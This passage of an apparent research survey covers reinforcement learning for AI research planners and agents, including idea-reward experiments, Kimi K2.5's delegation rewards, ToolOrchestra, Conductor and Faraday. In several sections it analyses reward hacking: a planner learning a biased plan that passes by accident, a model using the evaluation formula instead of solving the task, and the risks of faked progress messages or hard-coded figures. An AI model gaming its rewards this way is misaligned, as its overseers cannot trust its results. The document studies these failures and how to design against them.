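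The evidence on how much staleness a model can tolerate is mixed. Qu and colleagues compared using each batch for one update with spreading it over several. With several updates, the model improved faster at first, but then its reward declined, and it reached 66.8% on GAIA instead of 68.9%. They suspect that small mismatches add up over a long attempt. By contrast, *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) adapts GRPO so that 4,096 updates on math problems need only four rounds of attempts. Four rounds of three-month projects would take a year. But each round would have to include at least 32,768 projects (1,024 updates with 32 attempts each), all planned before the model had learned from any of them.

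Reusing old attempts can also avoid the wait. *Replay, Don't Resample* trains one model on the logged attempts of several specialist models, and a step takes 110 seconds because nothing new has to run. *ML-Agent* (2025) collects partly finished machine learning projects before training begins. The model then practices choosing the next action from those starting points, so it doesn't have to carry out every project in full. This works well for judging a single action by its immediate effect, but it gives no credit to an early decision whose benefit appears ten steps later.

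The most promising reply is to replace the slow source of feedback with a fast simulation. On December 1, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI published a new version of its research agent, trained entirely in simulated search environments, according to its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. Chen, Faria and colleagues describe in *DR Tulu 2* how they built each environment. They had an agent explore a collection of documents and write questions along with a way to check the answers. They then simulated the searches a model would probably make for each question and downloaded the matching web pages once. During training, the model searched only these stored pages.

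Simulation cut the time that an attempt spent waiting for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8, and the bill for search services from $4,548 to $17.52. In tests on the live web, the untrained model averaged 27.5%, a model trained on the live web 35.4%, and a model trained in simulation 38.2%. Training in simulation was therefore at least as good as training on the live web, although earlier projects had reported a loss. A weaker search engine in the simulation led to better results on the live web, because the model learned to search more persistently.

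This is strong evidence that simulation can speed up training for one kind of research. It works because the web pages already exist, so someone can store them in advance, whereas the outcome of a new experiment doesn't exist until someone runs it. A lab could store the results of thousands of past training runs, and a planner could then compare optimizers in milliseconds by looking up the relevant runs. But if the planner needed a run that nobody had done, the lab would have to carry it out or predict its result. Smaller experiments are faster too, but they can give a different answer, as with the optimizers whose advantage shrank on larger models.

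### Confounded feedback

Even with fast and frequent results, a planner has to learn from projects whose success depends on much more than the plan. A simple model separates the two:

$$R = P + E$$

Here $R$ is the result of the project, $P$ is the effect of the plan, and $E$ is the effect of execution and luck. As an illustration, say that $P$ has a standard deviation of 1 from plan to plan and $E$ has a standard deviation of 3 from run to run. If the lab runs each plan $n$ times and takes the average, the share of the variation in results that comes from the plans is

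$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 3^2/n}$$

With one run per plan, the reliability is 0.10, so 90% of the variance in project outcomes is unrelated to the quality of the plans. Reliability rises to 0.5 with nine runs per plan and to 0.8 with 36.

Now suppose that the lab wants to know which of two plans is better, and the true difference between them is 1. By the usual standards of a 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting a difference that really exists), it needs

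$$n = \frac{2 \times 3^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{1^2} \approx 142$$

runs of each plan. That is 284 three-month projects, or 71 years of project time, to settle one question about planning.

Training doesn't have to settle any single comparison, so the problem is less serious than this suggests. If the lab runs each of the two plans once, the better one comes out ahead 59% of the time. Updates will be right somewhat more often than wrong, and over many projects the luck averages out. Since the results have a variance of 10 instead of 1, the model needs roughly ten times as many attempts as it would if only the plan mattered. GRPO also removes one confounder, the difficulty of the question, because all the attempts in a group are at the same question.

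Luck cancels out only if it is independent of the plan, and often it isn't. A longer plan gives the workers more opportunities to make a mistake. If a perfect plan has ten essential subtasks and the workers get each one right 90% of the time, all ten go right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the plan fails 65% of the time.

In the optimizer example, suppose plan A, the fair comparison, has ten such subtasks. Plan B, which leaves the old optimizer untuned and so always finds in favor of the new one, has two. A project with a failed subtask produces no usable answer, and the new optimizer is better in half of the training cases. Plan A then earns the reward 35% of the time. Plan B gets through its subtasks 81% of the time and is right by accident in half of those cases, so it earns the reward about 40% of the time. Training will teach the planner to prefer plan B, and more data will strengthen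 that preference. A planner that did no research and always recommended the new optimizer would earn the reward even more often, 50% of the time.

This is partly reasonable, because a planner with unreliable workers should keep its plans short. If the workers get more than about 92% of subtasks right, plan A beats plan B. Plan A also improves if it includes checks. If the planner notices every failed subtask and has it redone once, each subtask succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan succeeds 90% of the time. Outcome rewards can therefore teach a planner to check its workers' results, but in this setup they can't penalize an accidentally correct answer. A better reward would depend on an answer that is hard to guess, such as the size of the speedup at full scale, instead of a yes or no.

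The obvious way to reduce the effect of luck is to run each plan several times. That helps a lab that wants to judge one plan, but it is a poor use of a training budget. With $N$ project runs in total and $m$ runs per plan, the variance of the average lesson is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{m + 9}{N}$$

under the same assumptions as before. It is lowest at $m = 1$. If the lab can afford 900 runs, it learns more about planning in general from 900 different plans than from 100 plans run nine times each. Repeating a plan is worthwhile mainly when writing plans is expensive compared with carrying them out, or when the lab wants to pick out a few plans as models to imitate.

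Holding the workers fixed while the planner learns takes less compute. It also keeps changes in the workers' skill from being mistaken for changes in plan quality, though it doesn't make the workers more reliable. Researchers can also assign credit more finely within an attempt. *AREX* (2026), which trains a research agent, found that most steps in a long attempt are routine and a few decide the result, so it gives those few an extra reward on top of the shared one.

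Another option is to train a model to estimate how well a project is going, so that the planner gets feedback before luck has much effect on the outcome. A good estimate would make feedback less sparse, slow and confounded, but it is hard to produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends GRPO for research agents because it needs no such estimate, and gives "having read 3 papers and written partial code" as an example of progress that is hard to value. An experienced researcher could at least make a decent guess, which suggests that the task is possible.

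### How people learn to plan research

Human researchers face the same three problems. They get better quickly at tasks such as debugging code or designing a single experiment, because the results come within minutes or days. Judgment about which project to pursue, or how to divide it up, takes much longer to develop, because feedback takes months or years.

Experienced researchers are generally much better planners than beginners. They must be learning from something other than whether their projects succeeded, because by the calculations above, those outcomes could teach them very little. A researcher who finishes two projects a year has completed 20 after a decade. The pass/fail results of those projects contain at most 20 bits, and telling two ways of planning apart could take 284 projects.

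Patel made a similar point when talking to Karpathy, using the example of a founder who finds out after ten years whether her business has worked. She has learned a great deal by then, but not by becoming slightly more likely to repeat everything she did if the business succeeded. Karpathy answered that people review their work and decide which parts went well and which didn't. He knew of nothing equivalent in the language models of October 2025, although he had seen early papers that tried to add it.

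Researchers also learn from other people's projects. A mentor can explain in five minutes why an experiment won't distinguish between two hypotheses, which the student would otherwise take three months to find out. A student who predicts the mentor's answer before asking gets a correction each time the prediction is wrong. Published papers provide many more examples, though they mostly describe projects that worked.

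The success of human researchers therefore shows that a learner can acquire this skill from few projects, provided it gets a lot of information from each one. It doesn't support the idea that pass/fail rewards are enough. If anything, it favors rewarding plans and intermediate results, which is closer to what a mentor does. The comparison is imperfect, though. Researchers tend to become confident in their judgment well before it is accurate, so they may be worse planners than they seem. A model also has advantages, since it can learn from thousands of projects run in parallel and starts out having read far more than any student.

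To imitate the human method, a model would review each finished project, identify the decisions that mattered and learn from them. But the review has to find the real cause of the outcome. A reviewer of plan B will see the mistake only if it already knows that an untuned baseline can produce an impressive speedup.

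## Experiments that reward ideas by their measured results

Some machine learning experiments give feedback in less than half an hour. Si and colleagues used such experiments for the closest test so far of pure outcome reward in research. They trained a model to propose research ideas and scored each idea by how well it worked in an experiment.

### How an idea gets its score

The model describes its idea in plain language, and an automated executor implements and tests it. Within the executor, a second language model reads the idea and the existing code and writes ten versions of the necessary change in parallel. If a version doesn't fit into the existing code, the second model can revise it up to twice. The executor takes the first version that fits, runs the experiment when GPUs are free, and returns the result. Training changes only the model that proposes ideas.

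Si and colleagues built two research environments around this executor. The pre-training environment starts from a script that trains a language model of 124 million parameters on web text. People compete publicly to make such a script reach a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible (the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen). The researchers instead fixed the training time at 25 minutes and set the reward to 1 divided by the final loss. The post-training environment starts from an implementation of GRPO that teaches math to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and the reward is that model's accuracy on validation problems. In both environments, an idea whose code failed to run got a reward of 0.

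Qwen3-30B proposed the ideas and was trained with ordinary GRPO. Each environment had a single prompt, containing the code and a request to improve it, so all the ideas in a round formed one large group. The groups had 256 ideas in post-training and 128 in pre-training. Each pre-training idea needed eight GPUs, so testing a whole group at once took 1,024 GPUs. The 68 rounds of pre-training included about 8,700 experiments.

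### The average rose, but the best idea didn't improve

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds in post-training, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds in pre-training. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear trend.

The average rewards could have risen even if the model had learned only which ideas run and nothing about which ideas are good. The unchanged post-training code scores 0.48, which is higher than the average proposal scored either before or after training. If every idea that ran had merely matched the existing code, an increase in the share of ideas that ran from 53% to 71% would produce the whole improvement. In pre-training, an increase from 63% to 80% would do the same. Si and colleagues also express the pre-training result as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these numbers are just the reciprocals of the average rewards, which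 count failures as zeros.

The proposals also became less varied. Before reinforcement learning, 51 of the 128 proposals for pre-training were one of two simple ideas: replacing one standard normalization layer with another, or averaging the model's weights over several points in training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. That left only 9 other proposals in a round, down from 77, so a lab would need to run more than eight times as many experiments to see the same number of other ideas. This diversity collapse resembles the falling pass@k of models trained on mathematics.

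The model's thinking before each proposal also became much shorter in both environments. In R1-Zero, outcome training had the opposite effect.

### Why failed code counts against the idea

In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed the longest thinking ran less often than those that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer thinking leads to more complex ideas, which the executor more often gets wrong, so the model learns to think less and propose simpler ideas. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the size of the rewards makes it plausible.

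The existing pre-training code reaches a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best idea in the entire study, which came from a different method, reached 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. If 63% of a group's ideas match the existing code and the rest fail, GRPO would score the possible results like this:

| Result of the idea | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The code fails to run | 0 | −1.31 |
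| It runs and improves nothing | 0.307 | 0.76 |
| It matches the best idea in the study | 0.318 | 0.84 |

The model gains almost no reward by finding an excellent idea instead of a useless one, but loses a lot if the code crashes. An idea as good as the best in the study would have to run more than 96% of the time to earn as much on average as a useless idea that always runs. The imbalance is smaller for post-training, where the best recipe scored 0.694 and would need to run only 69% of the time to match the baseline.

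Whether an idea runs depends heavily on which model implements it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% ran, but only 42% of the same ideas ran when GPT-5 implemented them. In pre-training, the share fell from 90% to 78%. The choice of implementer therefore confounds the feedback on an idea, and it would confound the feedback on a planner's work in the same way.

A more realistic reward would help somewhat. A lab whose new idea crashes still has its old code, so it has lost only one experiment. Suppose a post-training idea scores 0.694 half the time and crashes otherwise. If a crash scores 0, the idea averages 0.347, which is below the baseline of 0.48. If a crash scores the same as the baseline, the idea averages 0.587, which is above it. But a crash would then score better than an experiment that runs and makes things slightly worse. In the study's search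 for post-training methods, each model's algorithmic ideas scored below the baseline on average, so a model might learn that crashing is the safer choice.

Researchers could also try to fix the executor or the training objective. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) turned this choice into a test question for language models. GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve the executor, which the test counted as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the objective, reasoning that over 90% of the ideas already ran. But that figure comes from Claude models implementing their own pre-training ideas. When GPT-5 implemented ideas from several models, 42% to 78% ran.

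Still, Opus's argument has merit, because even a perfect executor wouldn't prevent the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximizing average reward. If two equally good ideas each have an advantage of 0.5, but one appears 51 times in a group and the other once, the advantages add up to 25.5 for the common idea and 0.5 for the rare one, so training makes the common idea even more common. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer feedback loop. The proposed remedy is to divide each reward by its outcome's probability, which cancels the effect of being common. For research ideas, someone would first have to decide when two proposals count as the same idea.

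### Searching without training

Si and colleagues also used the executor for evolutionary search, which does not change the model's weights. In each round, they put earlier ideas and their results into the model's prompt. They asked it for some new ideas that combined the strengths of those that had beaten the baseline, and for others completely different from any tried before. The search ran for ten rounds, with 50 or 80 ideas in each.

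| | Baseline | Search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training time to target | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

The human results come from a Stanford class that was assigned the same post-training problem and from the public pre-training competition. In the second round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best post-training recipe, which removed parts of GRPO that limit how much each update can change the model and used carefully tuned settings.

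Search needs only one idea to succeed. A failed idea wastes an experiment but doesn't make the model less likely to try something similar later. With GPT-5, search also did better than drawing the same number of independent ideas, so the model was benefiting from earlier results.

These results don't show that search is simply better than reinforcement learning. The search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all much stronger than the 30-billion-parameter model in the training experiment, and only Opus kept improving over the ten rounds. The 69.4% is also the highest of 500 scores on the same validation problems that guided the search, so some of it is luck. Search also doesn't teach the model a lasting skill, so the next problem needs hundreds of new experiments, which is practical for 25-minute training runs but not for three-month projects.

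### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Si and colleagues tried three remedies in the post-training environment and stopped each early for lack of a clear gain. Adding earlier ideas and their results to the prompt made no significant difference. A bonus for longer responses prevented the thinking from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for repeating words from the previous round's ideas kept the proposals varied in wording, and the reward rose about as much as without the penalty.

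A later paper, *REI* (2026), suggests why the last remedy did so little. It also used GRPO to train a model to propose ideas, and found that the proposed methods became much less varied while the wording stayed diverse. A model can describe the same idea in many ways, so penalizing repeated words need not make its methods more varied. Balancing the training examples across types of method barely helped either. *REI* suggests that more accurate verification could even make the narrowing worse, because it preserves the ranking of methods more faithfully. That is a reason to doubt that a better executor would be enough.

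In *REI*, training improved both the model's average score and its best score out of eight proposals on the tasks it trained on, so training can raise the best score as well as the average. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best of eight hardly changed.

A simple bonus for randomness doesn't reliably prevent collapse in reasoning models, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). It describes better results from bonuses for final answers that the model has rarely given before. A more radical option is to stop maximizing the average. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses an objective that, for a single starting point, is

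$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward. As *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains, this equals the average reward when $\beta$ is close to zero and approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows. Take a safe idea that always scores 0.48 and a bold one that scores 0.694 half the time and 0 otherwise. By the average, the safe idea wins by 0.48 to 0.347. With $\beta$ = 10, the bold idea wins by about 0.625 to 0.48.

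### Does a planner need to be brilliant or reliable?

When a model proposes research ideas, the quality of its best idea matters most. A lab can test a hundred easily tested ideas, keep the one that works and discard the rest, so a model that produces one breakthrough and 99 failures is more useful than one that produces a hundred tiny improvements.

A lab usually carries out only one plan for a project, so a planner that is sound nine times out of ten is better than one that is occasionally brilliant and otherwise useless. The objective with a large $\beta$ would train the second kind. Some loss of diversity would be welcome if it removed only bad plans, as when a planner learns to always tune both optimizers equally.

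So the flat best score in the experiment by Si and colleagues is weaker evidence against training planners than against training models to have ideas. It is more worrying that the model raised its average by settling on what the executor could handle, because a planner with unreliable workers could settle on plan B in the same way. Variety also matters more across projects than within one. A routine that works for comparing optimizers may be useless for finding out why a model fails on long documents, and the results of *REI* on new tasks suggest that such narrowing is a real danger.

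Variety among the plans for a project becomes useful again if the lab can compare them with little effort before running one. The lab could then sample many plans and run the most promising one, which wouldn't help if the model always wrote the same plan.

The experiment also leaves the question about planners open for other reasons. Most importantly, each proposal was a single change to existing code, so the model had no project to break down. Each environment had only one prompt, so the model never had to adapt its proposals to a new problem and could raise its score with two stock answers. A larger model might also have had better ideas to reinforce.

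### Rewarding complete solutions

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, to carry out its ideas as well as propose them. For each of 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, the model had to outline a solution in a few sentences and write the complete program. The reward was the program's score on test data.

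These programs take very different amounts of time to run, which creates a bias if the model learns from results as they arrive. In a period of length $T$, the number of results from solution $x$ is roughly

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model proposes it and $\Delta t_x$ is its running time. If the model is equally likely to propose a one-second program and a 115-second program, the fast one produces 115 times as many updates. In a task about predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, uncorrected training settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. Yang and colleagues then multiplied each update by the program's running time, which cancels the bias. One of the solutions they found took 115 seconds and scored 0.66. Running times still tended to fall during training, just less quickly.

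If a lab updated a planner whenever a project finished, the training would have the same bias toward short projects, and the lab could correct it in the same way. But a three-month project would then count as much as 13 one-week projects while providing only one result, so luck in that result would affect the planner 13 times as much as luck in the result of a one-week project.

The follow-up by Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, deliberately makes time expensive. A program with score $r$ and running time $\delta$ earns

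$$\tilde r = r - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

where $\hat\rho$ is an estimate of how much reward the model could earn per unit of time. Without a further rule, a program that crashed on its first line would beat every honest attempt, because it would cost almost no time. Tian and Yang therefore charge every failure the full time limit and a penalty of 10 points. Within the same time budget on 22 Kaggle tasks, their model did 19.2% better than one trained on scores alone, on an average that leaves out the tasks with the highest and lowest improvement. In one task, it replaced a slow model on two kinds of features with a simple model on one kind, and got a better result in 5 seconds instead of 13.

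Penalizing time spent makes sense when the score shows whether a shortcut worked. But in the optimizer example, the penalty would further encourage the planner to choose plan B, where a false speedup makes the shortcut look successful.

### Partial credit for unfinished work

Small models often write programs that crash before producing any predictions. Yang and colleagues gave these programs partial credit, so that one that failed at the last step scored higher than one that couldn't load its data. A separate copy of the model inserted print statements such as "loaded data" and "trained model" into the code. A program that failed completely got −10, and each message that appeared added 0.1. A program that ran to the end got its actual score. Yang and colleagues kept the separate copy unchanged during training and had it insert the messages because the model being trained could have learned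 to print them without doing the work.

Training was faster with partial credit. Without it, some runs never produced a valid solution, including one on a task about plant diseases. The researchers had already excluded tasks where the untrained model produced no valid solutions in 128 attempts, so this is another case where training on outcome rewards alone depends on the model already being able to produce some valid solutions.

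After training, the small model's best solutions beat those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model working inside a search program, by 22% on average. They were also far better than the small model's best solutions before training, unlike in the experiment by Si and colleagues. This before-and-after comparison isn't exact, because the untrained model worked inside the search program while the trained one made 128 attempts. Half of the training prompts asked the model to improve an earlier solution, which adds some of the benefits of search and may also have contributed to the gain. These prompts led to better final results on 10 of the 12 tasks.

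The outline was part of the rewarded text, so this training could improve a model's choice of approach, but it didn't test decomposition. Yang and colleagues decided in advance that a project consists of loading data, building a model, training it and making predictions, and they gave credit for those steps. If a planner chooses its own subtasks, there is no such list to base credit on. The researchers also trained a separate model for each task, limited each solution to 1,024 tokens, and left breaking a complex problem into components to future work.

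A model can also score well on test data without doing the intended task. In one task, the model had to learn which phrases in a tweet express its sentiment. It wrote code that used the evaluation formula to search for a high-scoring phrase, without any machine learning. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, instead use a judge that inspects the code and the whole attempt.

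### Training on research tasks written by physicists

BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), released on December 2, comes closer to full research projects. BenchFlow, a company that builds tests and training tasks for AI agents, started from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 320 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on research tasks written by physicists. The resulting model scored higher than GLM-5.3-Flash on all five benchmarks that BenchFlow reported:

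| Benchmark | GLM-5.3-Flash | Feynman-0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics (whole physics projects) | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks across the sciences) | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 35.8% | 37.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.5% | 89.8% |

The gain on FrontierPhysics is the most relevant to planning, because its projects take hours and run from start to finish. But the gain is small, with 4 of 56 projects solved compared with about one for the baseline. Differences in test conditions may explain some of it. BenchFlow allowed its model three times the nominal time limit on FrontierPhysics and Terminal-Bench-Science, and took the baseline scores on both from another organization's tests. On Terminal-Bench-Science, that organization also used a different program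 to run the agent and a limit of 8 hours instead of 24.

The result still gives some support to the view that developers can create research tasks with usable rewards. BenchFlow finished its original training tasks before the release of FrontierPhysics and both Terminal-Bench tests, so it couldn't have modeled those tasks on the published questions. In BenchFlow's own run, the new model solved six Terminal-Bench-Science tasks that GLM-5.3-Flash didn't, and five of them were outside physics. But a model can solve more projects because it plans better, writes better code or gives up less easily, and the benchmark scores don't separate these causes. To find out whether the planning improved, someone would have to give both models' plans to the same workers and compare the results.

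## Training the planner while the workers stay fixed

Some researchers freeze the workers during training, so that only the planner's weights change and every plan goes to workers of the same quality. If results improve, the improvement can't come from better workers.

A planner's rollout then contains both the planner's own text and the workers' replies. The planner reads the replies, but the training algorithm treats them as part of the environment, like search results or program output, and leaves their tokens out of the update. In the optimizer example, an update could make the planner more likely to write "tune the learning rate for both optimizers", but it couldn't make a worker better at writing the tuning script.

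Freezing doesn't protect a good plan from a worker's bug, so the lab still needs many attempts to average out such accidents.

### Kimi K2.5 and the reward for delegating

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model of that name as a planner, using workers that ran on fixed, earlier versions of the model. The planner has one tool that creates a worker with a name and a role description, and another that gives the worker a task. To save compute, Moonshot began with small workers and switched to larger ones later.

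Moonshot froze the workers because it expected joint training to be unstable and to make credit ambiguous. The planner's reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ is the outcome reward for the whole task, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the planner for creating workers. Moonshot added the second term because planners tended to settle into doing everything themselves, one step at a time, which it calls serial collapse. This probably happens because an untrained planner delegates badly. Its early attempts with workers then score worse than its attempts alone, so training discourages delegation before the planner has learned how to do it.

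A planner could collect $r_{\text{parallel}}$ by creating dozens of workers with pointless subtasks. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$, based on the share of subtasks that workers complete, is meant to prevent this.

Suppose that four attempts at a hard question all fail, that two of them used workers, and that $\lambda_1$ is 0.2. For simplicity, we ignore $r_{\text{finish}}$ and let $r_{\text{parallel}}$ be 1 with workers and 0 without. The attempts with workers then get a reward of 0.2 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.1. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives the attempts with workers an advantage of 0.1 and the others −0.1. With the outcome reward alone, all four advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from these attempts.

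Here the planner learns only that delegating is good, whether or not the subtasks made sense. Rewarding the finish rate also leaves a loophole, since a planner could hand out subtasks so easy that no worker ever fails. Moonshot therefore gradually lowers the weights on both extra rewards to zero during training. By the end only the outcome is rewarded, so the planner keeps delegating where it helps. Like the partial credit that Sun and colleagues used for their programming puzzles, the extra rewards get the model to a point where it can learn from outcome rewards alone.

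### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt may run. It counts critical steps, which measure how long the attempt takes when workers run at the same time:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

An attempt has $T$ stages. In stage $t$, the planner takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and worker $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ steps. Among the workers in each stage, only the slowest one's steps count.

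Say the planner takes one step to hand out three subtasks, the workers need 5, 8 and 6 steps, and the planner takes one more step to write the answer. The first stage has 1 + 8 = 9 critical steps and the second has 1, for 10 in all. The total number of steps is 1 + 5 + 8 + 6 + 1 = 21.

If the planner splits the eight-step subtask into two independent halves of four steps, the slowest worker needs only six steps and the count falls from 10 to 8, while the total stays at 21. The limit therefore encourages the planner to find the longest subtask and break it up, which is part of good decomposition.

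But the measure doesn't count waste that happens in parallel. A fourth worker that spends eight steps on something useless raises the total steps from 21 to 29 but leaves the critical steps at 10. That may be acceptable when workers only read web pages. In machine learning research, each worker may occupy several GPUs, so a lab would also have to limit the total steps.

### What the workers added to Kimi K2.5

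Moonshot trained the planner on artificial tasks that one agent could hardly finish within the step limit, such as searching many independent sources or analyzing long documents. The prompts never told the model to use workers. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. Moonshot then compared the finished model with and without workers:

| Benchmark | Alone | With workers |
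|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the version with workers also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

A simpler technique produces much of the same gain on BrowseComp. A single agent's context, the text it can take into account at once, fills up during a long search. When Moonshot let the agent discard its history whenever this happened, its score rose from 60.6% to 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the version with workers. Workers help partly because each starts with an empty context and sends back only its result.

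The table also doesn't show how much the training contributed, because it has no column for an untrained planner with the same workers. None of these benchmarks consists of research projects. The answers already exist on web pages or in files, and most of the pieces can be looked up independently. Moonshot's own test includes downloading files in bulk and reading more than 100 documents, which are very easy to divide. In the optimizer example, by contrast, the result at one model size may change what the lab should try next.

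### Small planners that direct stronger models

For a smaller system, there is a comparison with an untrained planner. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter planner to call search engines, a code interpreter and other language models, including much larger ones such as GPT-5. The planner works in up to 50 turns and receives each result before choosing the next call. A right answer earns a reward that also depends on the cost, the time taken and the user's stated preferences about tools. A wrong answer earns 0, so the planner can't raise its reward by giving up early to save money.

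On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.6% before this training and 37.1% after it. The average cost per question, across this and a second benchmark, fell from 27.6 to 9.2 cents. Since only the planner changed, the improvement must come from how it used the same tools and workers.

With only basic tools, GPT-5 scored 35.1% on the same exam. When Su and colleagues also let it call other models, its score dropped to 21.2% because it gave most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. So a strong model doesn't automatically delegate well, and a much smaller one can learn to delegate better.

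*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter planner, the Conductor, which has to plan further ahead because it writes its entire plan before any worker starts. The plan lists up to five subtasks, the worker for each, and the earlier results that each worker may see. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for a plan that the program can't read. Training took 200 GRPO updates on 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

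Early in training, the Conductor's subtasks were sensible, but its plans didn't include checking. Later it often assigned one worker to devise an approach, another to carry it out and a third to verify the result. It also learned to use about two workers for factual questions and three or four for difficult programming problems. The reward included no term for verification or the number of workers. This supports the second premise of the optimists' argument more strongly than a model changing its approach in the middle of a proof does, because the Conductor assigns work to others. However, its prompt contained examples of successful plans, so it didn't invent delegation on its own.

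Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version with 3 billion parameters. Both versions learned to choose the same workers in the same proportions, but the larger one got better results, which the researchers attribute to better-written instructions. So a planner can choose the right worker and still be less accurate because its instructions are poor.

The planner matters less when the workers are strong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the Conductor scored 64.3% and GPT-5 alone 57.5% when all the workers could reason only briefly. When they could reason at length, the scores were 83.9% and 82.9%. A planner may have little to do on a single programming problem once a worker can solve it alone.

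Rewards based almost entirely on outcomes can therefore teach a planner to divide a problem and delegate the parts, at least when the problem has a short, checkable answer. This leaves open whether the approach works for research, where a plan has to include experiments.

### Faraday: a planner for replicating research

The most direct test so far is Faraday, the planner that Falck and colleagues trained to replicate figures from scientific papers. Faraday has 27 billion parameters. Its worker is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.5, which has about 5 trillion parameters by one outside estimate. Faraday can run several Codex sessions in parallel, give each a deadline, and continue or restart a session.

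For each task, Falck and colleagues removed one results figure from a paper. Faraday gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, internet access, one seventh of an H200 GPU and one hour. It has to run real experiments and produce the missing figure and a short write-up. If the original experiment is too large, Faraday should run the most faithful smaller version. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting.

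These tasks require several of the decisions that make up decomposition. Faraday has to choose what to scale down without losing the effect the figure shows, divide the hour among experiments, write briefs, and decide when a result is good enough. Codex isn't shown the task, so each brief has to contain everything relevant, including the GPU and the time available. Faraday's prompt provides some of the advice on delegation, with instructions to leave all coding to Codex and to make many small requests with one deliverable each. But the untrained model, with the same prompt and worker, did worse than every other agent tested.

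Training took 659 updates, each with eight attempts at each of ten tasks, for a total of nearly 53,000 attempts. The time limit was 30 minutes for the first 382 updates and an hour after that.

### How Faraday earned its reward

No program can check whether a scaled-down experiment is a faithful replication, so Faraday's reward came from a judge. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric without seeing the original figure. The judge, another Codex agent running on GPT-5.5, then had ten minutes to inspect an attempt. It could see the original figure, read the whole record of Faraday's work and rerun the code. It gave a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria and averaged them:

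- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really implements what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and compute
- whether it followed the rules and reported honestly

One rubric, for a figure comparing two versions of a neural network, gives an attempt 0 for implementation if it trains only one of them. A similar rubric could also catch the flaw in plan B in the optimizer example, as long as its author knows that both optimizers need tuning.

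In the later part of training, Falck and colleagues averaged three judgments of each attempt to reduce the noise in these scores. A simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task would have needed eight judgments to reach the same noise level.

This reward is given only after the attempt ends, but it depends on how Faraday worked as well as on what it produced, so it isn't a pure outcome reward. For example, a figure that looks right because the agent hard-coded the expected numbers should score badly. Faraday's success is therefore evidence that end-of-project grading can train a planner, but weaker evidence that grading only the final result would be enough.

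### Credit for individual turns

Falck and colleagues later replaced GRPO's uniform credit by having the judge also divide the credit among Faraday's turns. A turn is one message from Faraday, together with any tools it calls. If turn $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and the judge gives it weight $u_k$, the weights are rescaled so that

$$\sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

and each token in turn $k$ gets the advantage $u_k A$, where $A$ is the advantage of the whole attempt.

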